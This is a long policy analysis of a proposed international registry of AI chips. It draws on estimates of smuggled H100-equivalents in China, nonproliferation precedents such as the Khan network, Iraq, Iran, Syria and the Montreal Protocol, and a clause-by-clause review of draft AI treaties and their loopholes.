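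The data measure holdings in H100 equivalents (H100e), not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The figure of 1.1 million for China also suggests that the unit is H100e. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s sold to China, which would exceed that figure if it counted chips, but they amount to only 224,000 H100e.

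The ownership data are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are estimates and do not follow individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides up the sales of Nvidia and other designers using company accounts and analysts' estimates of each customer's share. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the data do not cover which country the chips are in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a separate search of permits, company documents and satellite images has matched only 15% of the world total to particular buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

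"Other" is what remains after subtracting the known owners' chips, so any error in counting those chips also changes "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records one such error, corrected on 15 April 2026. Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e. The error was as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for. If their figures predate the correction, their 3.4 million should be about 2.4 million.

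Most of "Other" probably belongs to ordinary owners such as small cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Tesla alone reports 120,000 H100e. But the category probably also includes the smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes they did not come from the largest buyers. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e to the million unaccounted for would therefore count many chips twice.

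These figures describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. It also lists a newer dataset, based on customs records and domestic production, which puts about 10% of the computing capacity added since 2022 in China. The ownership data put Chinese customers' share at just over 5%. The difference doesn't measure smuggling, because the newer dataset extends to a later date and counts chips by location instead of by owner.

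### What the treaty would inherit

Most existing chips would enter the registry on a treaty's first day through their owners' declarations. The registry could quickly cover much of the world's capacity, since five American companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Small owners would take longer, and some would miss the deadline through carelessness.

Smuggled chips would enter the registry only if the country where they are held, usually China, declared them or made their owners do so. Chinese law does not forbid selling export-controlled chips, as Epoch AI points out, so the owners would have little to fear from their own government, though they might still worry about American sanctions. The government might also leave some chips undeclared to keep a secret reserve.

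Other countries could not use the estimates to check the declaration. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100e, that might be all of them, or it might leave out more than a million. A declaration of 20,000 would look suspicious, but almost anything above 200,000 would be believable.

The stock would also differ from the estimates, which count arrivals up to the end of 2025. Smugglers have brought in more chips since then, and some of the earlier ones have broken down. Other countries may hold smuggled chips too. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

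Inspectors would then have to look for anything undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre of about 10,000 H100e, which draws around 10 megawatts, if its owner makes no effort to hide it. Its cooling equipment is visibly far too large for the building. At 1,000 H100e, the chillers look like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and its electricity use resembles that of millions of other businesses.

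The 10,000 figure is based on a single open-source study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owner of an illegal data centre would presumably try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult.

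Newer chips are easier to hide because satellites detect cooling, and newer chips need less of it for the same amount of computing. According to the power figures in Epoch AI's methodology, a B200 does about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as an H100, so a site that draws the same power can hold about 1.8 times as many H100-equivalents (H100e). Chips boxed in a warehouse give off no heat, but they do no computing until they are plugged in.

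Hiding all 660,000 H100e at sites of 10,000 each would take 66 secret data centres, each with staff, builders and an electricity supply. If each site had only a 5% chance of exposure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 97%. A government hiding 20,000 H100e would need only two sites and, at the same odds, would have a 90% chance of keeping both secret.

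## Historical record: supplier groups and universal declaration treaties

States have built two kinds of regime to control goods such as uranium and nerve agents. In a supplier group, the states that make the goods agree on what their companies may not sell, and to whom. In a declaration treaty, each member reports what it holds or makes, and usually lets inspectors check the report. American chip controls work like a supplier group with one dominant supplier, while a universal registry would be a declaration treaty. A government could declare some of its chips and hide the rest, as others have done with uranium and nerve agents.

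### What supplier groups can see

CoCom, a committee of the United States and its Cold War allies, controlled sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. A member needed the consent of all the others before it could sell a listed item. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan evaded this rule by describing large computer-controlled milling machines as a simpler model in its licence papers. The Soviet Union could use the machines to shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale from a whistleblower at a trading company that had helped to arrange it.

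The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, and gives no member a veto. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, formed after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. Members of these groups agree on lists of goods, but each government issues licences under its own law, and the groups have no inspectors. China belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar or the Australia Group.

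The groups also keep no record of where licensed goods go. Albright and Hinderstein pointed out in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that NSG members told one another which sales they had refused but not which they had approved. A buyer Germany had refused would therefore have trouble in France, but nobody could add up what a successful buyer had acquired from ten countries.

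### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company affiliated with Urenco, a European uranium enrichment consortium. He stole designs for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. According to The Dispatch (2021), he then exploited weak European and Japanese export controls to buy parts for Pakistan's programme. When Pakistan moved to a better centrifuge, Khan had a surplus of old parts, and he began to export through many of the channels he had used for imports, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005).

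Iran received 500 old centrifuges in the mid-1990s, and North Korea probably received designs and a few samples. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, enough to make highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimated the order at about a million parts.

The network divided the work among workshops in several countries. Turkish companies assembled motors, power supplies and magnets, and a South African company built the equipment that feeds uranium gas in and out. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Malaysia made about 15% of the components. Libya was also to get its own workshop, with machine tools that came mostly from or through Spain and Italy. The workshops sent their goods to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there for Libya.

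SCOPE's part of the order shows why licensing missed all this. Malaysian police said the company built its factory to fill a $3.4 million order from a Dubai firm (Taipei Times, 2004). They concluded that the managers thought the deal was legitimate, and that to an untrained eye the parts could have been for petrochemical plants or water treatment (Malaysiakini, *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*). Malaysia was outside the NSG and had weak export laws, so officials had little reason to look closer.

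NSG membership did little good elsewhere. Because South Africa and Turkey were members, companies there could buy from other member states with almost no check on the final use. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the US Congress that Khan's network broke no laws in some of the countries it used. *Nuclear Black Markets* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) argued that export controls are only as good as their weakest link.

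Spies rather than licensing officers caught the network. The CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory and followed a shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. In October 2003 the authorities took five containers off the ship in Taranto, Italy. They missed the Turkish components on board, which went on to Libya. Libya handed them over after it gave up its weapons programme.

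The methods resemble those in the chip cases. The Institute for Science and International Security describes an alleged scheme, dating from at least January 2004, to send American electronic components to Iran through companies in the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore, among other places. Two decades later, prosecutors and reporters are tracing Nvidia chips through some of the same countries. The Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* documents a network in Pakistan and the Emirates that still buys controlled goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme, so the route is still in use even though its best-known user was exposed.

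The comparison fails on identification, though. Nobody could have looked up one of SCOPE's aluminium parts in a register, because nothing identified it individually and only an expert could tell what it was for. An H100 is a finished product with one maker and one obvious purpose. A registry would make it much harder to pass off an H100 as something else.

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called for universal, binding, treaty-based export controls. Albright and Hinderstein sketched how they might work: states would report sensitive exports and imports to an organisation with the legal right to verify them. These reports would resemble the transfer entries in a chip registry. Governments never agreed to such a system. In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt export controls but provided no means of verification.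 Three years later, Fitzpatrick called the follow-through feeble.

### Safeguards: a good record at declared sites

Iran and Libya bought from Khan while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so his network evaded a declaration treaty as well as a supplier group. Under the treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare its nuclear material and accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and IAEA inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample it. The inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

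This seems to have worked at declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards in about 50 years. The finding is based on finding no such case in a wide range of published sources, so it can't rule out an attempt that stayed secret. It also depends on what counts as an attempt, since Iraq came close to being a counterexample. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor, and cancelled the plan only because coalition bombing had accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed.

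Iraq's larger programme did not use the nuclear material Iraq had declared. At Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Iraq hadn't declared those buildings, and the inspectors had no routine right to enter them. The scale of the programme came out after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers.

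Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, without the IAEA noticing. Baker points out that the agreements were never meant to find such facilities, and cites a belief among the negotiators that intelligence agencies would find them. For a chip registry, the nuclear record is encouraging on detecting diversion of declared stock but poor on detecting undeclared production. The two are probably connected, since a government that knows inspectors will count its declared uranium has good reason to make its bomb material somewhere else.

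### The Additional Protocol and the need for tips

After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted as a template in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these with 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. Before the protocol, they could request a "special inspection" of a suspicious site, but they rarely did because by custom they first needed credible evidence of a violation. The IAEA held no special inspection after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007.

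Baker knows of no state that has built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant with a protocol in force. The record is short, however, and Iran is almost the only state known to have tested the protocol. Inspectors found processed uranium at all three suspect sites they sampled there, and Iran struggled to explain it. For most countries, the protocol produces slower and less definite results. Of the 132 states with both agreements in force in 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 and could not yet conclude that they had no undeclared nuclear activities.

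Inspectors who have the right to go anywhere still need to know where to look. According to Baker's review, the IAEA has inspected what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly because of information from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used its special postwar powers. Baker found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures led it to such a site first.

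A chip inspectorate would need tips from national intelligence agencies at least as much as earlier treaty inspectorates did. The best-equipped agencies belong to the United States and China, and each would have reasons to exaggerate what the other was hiding, or to keep quiet to protect a source. Neutral inspectors can settle an accusation by visiting the site, which is perhaps the strongest argument for having them even if they cannot find much on their own.

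### Iran since 2025: accounts without access

Baker's finding now needs a qualification. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran had broken its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. That September, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo to restart inspections, but it lasted ten weeks.

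Inspectors last calculated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms. By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, Radio Farda's *آژانس* reports. No inspector has verified where the stock is since the attacks. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, and on 13 November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion, but it does leave the most important declared stock in the safeguards system unverified.

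The same could happen to a chip registry. Its entries would be reliable on the day of the last inspection and would then go out of date as fast as the holder could move the chips. A member could also point to Iran as a reason for declaring less. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the following day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Iran's enemies bombed its known sites, and a government that regards its data centres as military assets may hesitate to supply their addresses.

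Still, the accounts have kept some of their value, because other governments know there were 440.9 kilograms to look for. For the chips smuggled into China, they have only a very wide range of estimates. A chip registry that worked well for five years and then lost access would leave them with a much better starting point than they have today.

### Syria: an incomplete first declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. The convention bans chemical weapons, so Syria had to declare its whole stock for destruction under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria listed 26 locations. The OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there are about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria in recent weeks* (2026).

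Inspectors had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for years, but they reached many suspected sites only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those that Assad's forces used at Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Eastern Ghouta in 2013, Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports. That summer the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November inspectors identified what was probably more production or weapons equipment. By then the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج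 الأسد* (2026) reports.

Syria's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for undeclared chip stock, and it is discouraging. The treaty got rid of most of what Syria admitted to having, which was worth doing, but the rest stayed hidden for over twelve years, and inspectors reached it only after a revolution. Assad's forces had also revealed that they still had sarin by using it in 2017, after he had supposedly surrendered all of it, whereas a hidden data centre can run for its whole life without doing anything so visible.

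### The Montreal Protocol: smuggling inside a near-universal treaty

Unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, which have few lawful buyers, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were ordinary commercial goods, used in refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulating foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set a timetable for ending their production. Every UN member state eventually joined. Members report how much they make, import and export each year, but no international inspectorate visits the factories.

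The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop making CFCs for most uses by 1996 but gave developing countries until 2010, and Russia missed its deadline. Millions of older American cars still needed CFCs, and a federal tax had made the remaining legal supplies expensive. This encouraged smuggling, which estimates from the time put in the low tens of thousands of tonnes a year worldwide. Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to import, and others declared cargoes for re-export but sold them locally. In 1997 the protocol's members agreed to introduce import and export licences.

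A black market existed even though nearly every state was a member, because the rules differed from one member to the next. A chip treaty that gave some countries a longer deadline, or exempted second-hand chips, would encourage the same kind of trade. The CFC black market eventually shrank, partly because of the licences and partly because the old cars disappeared and legal production in the developing world ended.

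Atmospheric measurements later revealed undeclared production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although treaty members were reporting almost no production. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or somewhat more of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply.

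Finding the problem did not require inspectors to enter a factory, so states could not prevent the measurement by refusing visas. The method depended on CFC-11 escaping into the air and staying there for decades.

### How much of this applies to chips

The earlier equation for illicit supply had five terms, and history offers something close to an example of each.

| Source of illicit supply | Closest historical case | What exposed it |
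|---|---|---|
| Diverted declared stock | Iraq's plan for its reactor fuel, never carried out | Investigation after the Gulf War |
| Undeclared production | Iraqi enrichment; Chinese CFC-11 | Investigation after the Gulf War; air measurements |
| Undeclared stock | Syria's chemical bombs | Their use in attacks, then a new government |
| Supply through holdout states | Khan's sales from Pakistan, which never joined the NPT | Intelligence agencies |
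| Loose components | Centrifuge parts from Malaysia and Turkey | Intelligence agencies; Libya's disclosures |

Routine inspection of declared goods doesn't appear in the last column, partly because states that expect inspectors to count their declared stock tend to leave it alone. But the case for a chip registry depends on the other four terms being small, and the problems in the weapons treaties came from those terms.

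It is also hard to credit declarations alone for the good record at declared sites, because supplier controls operated throughout. A state that wanted to break its NPT promise had to find centrifuge parts that the NSG was trying to deny it, which took Libya years and large sums of money. Supplier groups also gave states a reason to accept inspection. According to Fitzpatrick, by 2007 only Brazil opposed an NSG rule that would have made the Additional Protocol a condition of civilian nuclear supply. These treaties are therefore weak evidence of how well a registry would work if it replaced export controls instead of adding to them.

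NPT members were also self-selected, since most states that joined did not want a bomb and several that did, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, stayed out. Baker cites a count of only seven states that pursued nuclear weapons as non-nuclear members. Even if none of those seven tried to divert declared material, the true rate of attempts among such states could be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level. Some of them also had little declared material worth taking. Almost every advanced economy wants as many AI chips as it can get, so a much larger share of a chip registry's members would be tempted to cheat.

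Detection would also be harder for AI than for uranium enrichment. Enrichment scatters uranium particles that inspectors can collect later, sometimes even after the owner has cleaned the building. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. With a day's notice, the operator of a small secret site could unplug its servers and drive them away, leaving no residue for inspectors to swab.

Because chips age quickly, a hidden stock of them would matter less over time, whereas Syria's bombs were still dangerous after a decade. But inspectors would also have less time. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya would have needed four or five years to assemble its centrifuge plant, so an investigation that took three could still succeed. About six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and its discovery. A buyer of smuggled accelerators can have them running within weeks, and after six years they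 would be nearly worthless.

The best counterargument is that the chip industry is much easier to watch. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the NSG's dual-use goods, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Khan could have a new workshop built in Malaysia for a few million dollars, but nobody can build a factory for H100s that way. Baker also counts this concentration in favour of chip treaties and concludes that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed.

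This argument is persuasive for undeclared production outside the existing factories, so Khan's network is a poor guide to how anyone would obtain new chips. Concentrated production does much less to prevent diversion after the sale. TSMC made nearly all of Nvidia's leading accelerators throughout 2024 and 2025, but the smugglers bought theirs from the many resellers and server customers further down the supply chain.

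## Treaty drafts: what a universal chip registry would require

To stop smugglers from buying through resellers, a treaty would have to track chips after their first sale. Researchers have worked on this since 2023, mostly because they want governments to be able to limit the training of dangerous AI systems. They worry about smuggling because it could get around those limits, and this affects which chips they would record.

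### From a proposal to a treaty text

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips store evidence of the training runs they took part in, so that inspectors could check whether anyone had broken a limit. The checks would be useless if someone could collect thousands of untracked chips, so he also wanted governments to monitor the supply chain. Baker published a review of nuclear inspections and their lessons for chip treaties the same year.

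Sastry and colleagues (2024) outlined an international registry of new, cutting-edge chips bound for AI supercomputers in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, while secret data centres are hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one large one. Inspectors could start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras straight away, but chips that report their own location would need better security first.

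In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further and wrote a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their treaty would ban large training runs, possibly for decades. A technical body would keep the chip register, under a council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The drafters call their numbers best guesses.

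### The most detailed draft, clause by clause

Under Article V, members must keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, where inspectors have continuous access. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over any network. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

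This would close the route that the Supermicro defendants allegedly used. Company-1 could not lawfully have kept thousands of servers in an undeclared warehouse, and dummy servers would have had little chance of fooling inspectors who were on site every day and could measure the site's power use.

The memory limit can cover clusters that fall well below the computing limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and it takes fewer newer chips to reach that total. Ten H200s exceed it, as do 14 H20s, although 14 H20s have the computing power of only about two H100s. The H100e unit understates the H20's usefulness, and the memory limit makes up for much of that. A single standard server with eight B200s exceeds the computing limit, at about 18 H100e.

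Members would have 120 days to submit a first register. For each cluster, they would have to give the location, the type and number of chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers "where available". They would not have to name the owners. The phrase "where available" also weakens the register, because an operator could replace an unnumbered working chip with a broken one of the same model without changing the entry. The first register would expose a member that left out a cluster other governments already knew about, but it would do little about chips that nobody knew about.

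Members must then update the register at least every 90 days. This would be too slow on its own, since a buyer can have smuggled chips running within weeks, but the transfer rule largely makes up for the delay. Anyone who plans to move chips, at home or abroad, needs the technical body's approval, and the member must give 14 days' notice. Inspectors may watch the move. In the Gatekeeper case, they would have heard about Hsu's purchase before Lenovo delivered anything. Members may report emergency transfers afterwards instead. A smuggler with help from officials could abuse this exception, though the technical body would still check where the chips ended up.

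Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell parts from them without permission. These rules stop anyone from diverting chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped. They also cover loose components, but only those from registered chips. Article VI extends tracking back to the factories to stop undeclared production, and sets a presumption of denial for sales to non-members.

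The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites outside the register, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected country must also accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to do much of the searching, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. An agency might well find a secret site, but its government would still need the other side's consent to inspect it.

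The 120-day deadline is probably unrealistic. An appendix to the draft sets out a slower timetable, in which authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 H100e take until the second year, so a register submitted on day 120 could lack many small clusters for another 20 months. The first register could still cover most computing capacity, because most of it is in a few large facilities, but the drafters admit that registering in stages gives states more chances to hide chips.

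### Registries that leave chips where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and list this draft as the only one that would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. The others rely more on knowing who has the chips and what the chips are doing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two records. Chipmakers would report their production and sales to a supply registry, and a separate chain-of-custody database would track each finished chip. Inspectors could use the supply registry to detect undeclared chips, which they could not do with a list of owners alone. If makers reported five million chips and owners declared 4.9 million, inspectors would know that 100,000 were missing, though not who had them.

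*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) focuses on checking what declared chips do. It describes six layers of checks, based on security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. The idea is that a cheat who defeated one layer would still have to get past the others.

National and allied schemes would require less diplomacy than a universal registry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose building the record from export licences, on which each seller would list the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Belfield suggests a registry run by the United States and its allies, with a unique identifier for every leading chip.

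| Proposal | Unit recorded | Threshold | Who reports | How entries are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips in each cluster, with location and connections | More than 16 H100e | Member states | Permanent access, cameras, challenge inspections |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips and their location | Open; may need to include small sites | States and data centres | Counts and cameras, or location signals from chips |
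| Sastry and colleagues | New chips for AI supercomputers | Cutting-edge chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Physical identifiers and chain of custody |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, supply registry | Production volumes, specifications and sales | High-performance chips, by an agreed benchmark | Chipmakers and suppliers | Surprise audits against factory, customs and purchase records |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, chain of custody | Each chip's identity, owner, location and declared use | The same | Makers first, then holders | Outside audits and automatic alerts |
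| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Declared chips and their workloads | Open | The parties under inspection | Six layers of technical and human checks |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Chips named in a licence | High-end chips | Sellers, to their own government | Inspections and camera feeds |
| Belfield | Each chip, from factory to destruction | State-of-the-art chips | Producers, sellers and resellers | Chain-of-custody rules and chip hardware in later phases |

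The proposals that depend mainly on sellers' reports would have accepted the front-company sales in the criminal cases. Sastry and colleagues also limit their registry to new chips, so it would not cover chips already sold.

Recording every chip's owner would fill a gap in the draft treaty. A register of clusters above a certain size would not show a company that bought chips for hundreds of addresses and kept each address below the limit. With a single list of owners, an inspector could see that one company had bought all those chips.

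### A thousand small holdings

Suppose a company has 1,000 separate holdings of 15 H100s each. Every holding is under both of the draft's limits, so none appears in the register. Together they are 15,000 H100e, worth about $470 million at the draft's 2025 prices. In one building the chips would draw roughly 15 megawatts, enough that their cooling equipment would be visible in satellite images, but each separate holding draws only about as much power as a dozen American homes.

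The draft lets members leave small stocks of chips unmonitored only if nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Members must also make "reasonable efforts" to watch for such clusters forming.

If the company links its holdings to train one model, they become a single cluster of 15,000 H100e that it should have declared. If it created the holdings by splitting up a large cluster after the treaty began, it has broken a separate rule against disaggregation, even if it never reconnects them. But if it bought the chips in small lots and runs each holding independently, it seems to have done nothing wrong, because the definition of a cluster depends on location and networking, not ownership.

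Inspectors would struggle to tell these cases apart because the register contains no leads, so they would need sales records, network data or a tip. At 20 challenge inspections a year, visiting every holding would take 50 years. The national police could visit them much faster, but only if their government wanted the company caught.

The 16-chip limit makes sense for the drafters' main purpose. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the point at which the treaty bans a training run. All 15,000 chips in the example could reach it in about 19 hours if they worked as efficiently as one cluster. They would lose much of that speed over ordinary internet connections, but even at a tenth of the speed they would finish in eight days. Scher and Thiergart warn that training across many sites may force inspectors to monitor fairly small data centres.

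The limit offers much less protection against a buyer who only wants to run existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Fifteen H100s have 1,200 gigabytes of memory, so each holding could run its own copy without any connection to the others.

A lower limit would make evasion take more work but would not end it. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100e, and the company would then need 1,875 holdings instead of 1,000. Their current limit is already stricter than those in two other proposals. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, Miotti and colleagues would start licensing at a processing speed equal to about 100 H100s, and Aguirre at about 1,000. Under Aguirre's limit, 15 sites could hold nearly all 15,000 chips.

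A better solution would be to record every accelerator and consolidate only the larger clusters. The drafters considered registering all chips and sales but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once members have catalogued the clusters. That may be true at first, when few owners have had any reason to keep chips in small lots, but the limit would then give them one.

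The draft also leaves unclear whether new chips could enter small holdings. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new chip until it is installed in a declared cluster, which would leave only older chips for everyone else. Yet in their commentary on Article V, the drafters discuss monitoring small sales to private buyers. If Article VI is read strictly, the 1,000 holdings could never add new chips and would slowly become obsolete, whereas if small sales are allowed, the company could keep buying.

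### What the proposals leave out

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such treaties into three tasks: preventing escape from monitored facilities, preventing uncontrolled acquisition of new chips, and detecting hidden capacity. "Escape" means any violation by a monitored facility, such as a secret training run. They conclude that existing proposals concentrate on preventing escape and pay less attention to acquisition and hidden capacity.

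Their tables support this only partly. They list 15 types of measure against escape, 11 against uncontrolled acquisition and 8 for finding hidden capacity. Across the eight proposals, these appear 56, 34 and 30 times respectively. But each escape measure appears in an average of 3.7 proposals, each acquisition measure in 3.1 and each detection measure in 3.8, so much of the apparent neglect comes from how many types of measure the tables list under each heading. Grouping the measures differently could change the result.

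The tables also list no chip location registry for the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although its chain-of-custody database would store where each chip is in use. With that correction, all eight proposals include a location registry. Two of the eight, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, have no entry for finding hidden capacity, which is better evidence of neglect.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty controlled all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when each member joined. They consider this control achievable because few factories make the chips, so governments could halt production as a last resort. If small sales went unregistered, new chips would keep reaching places that inspectors did not monitor, and the search would never end. Their optimism depends heavily on leaving out legal and commercial obstacles and assuming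 that members would enforce the rules at home.

### Cost, privacy and feasibility

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but note that owners could keep their chips, that renting computing from a distant data centre is already normal, and that governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. The transfer rule could be a bigger nuisance than moving the chips. Large data centres routinely replace failed chips, and waiting 14 days for each spare would be impractical. A presumption of approval for transfers between members would help, but the technical body would probably also need to approve spare parts in bulk.

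Record-keeping is the main expense for registries without consolidation. Belfield thinks chip companies are sophisticated enough to report every transfer, which is plausible for Nvidia and the big server makers but less so for small resellers. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that millions of portable chips a year would require an automated system, and that poorer countries might need money and technical help to run inspections. Sastry and colleagues left open the question of how to add a physical identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

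To protect privacy, they propose tracking only certain chips or large quantities. The draft treaty's exemption has much the same effect, since few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of H100s, but it also hides the 1,000 holdings. A registry could protect hobbyists and hide far less by exempting gaming cards while still recording every data-centre accelerator. Military and intelligence sites are a harder case. The draft allows them less intrusive inspections, though the proposal acknowledges that other members might consider that unfair.

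The drafters expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, but they still set the limit at 16, partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. They also acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with voluntary declarations of large data centres.

Few of these researchers see a registry as a replacement for export controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would build theirs on export licences, Belfield wants one to prevent chips from being diverted to forbidden customers, and the draft treaty restricts sales to non-members. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make monitoring easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to inspections.

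## Legal and strategic analysis: states that stay outside the treaty

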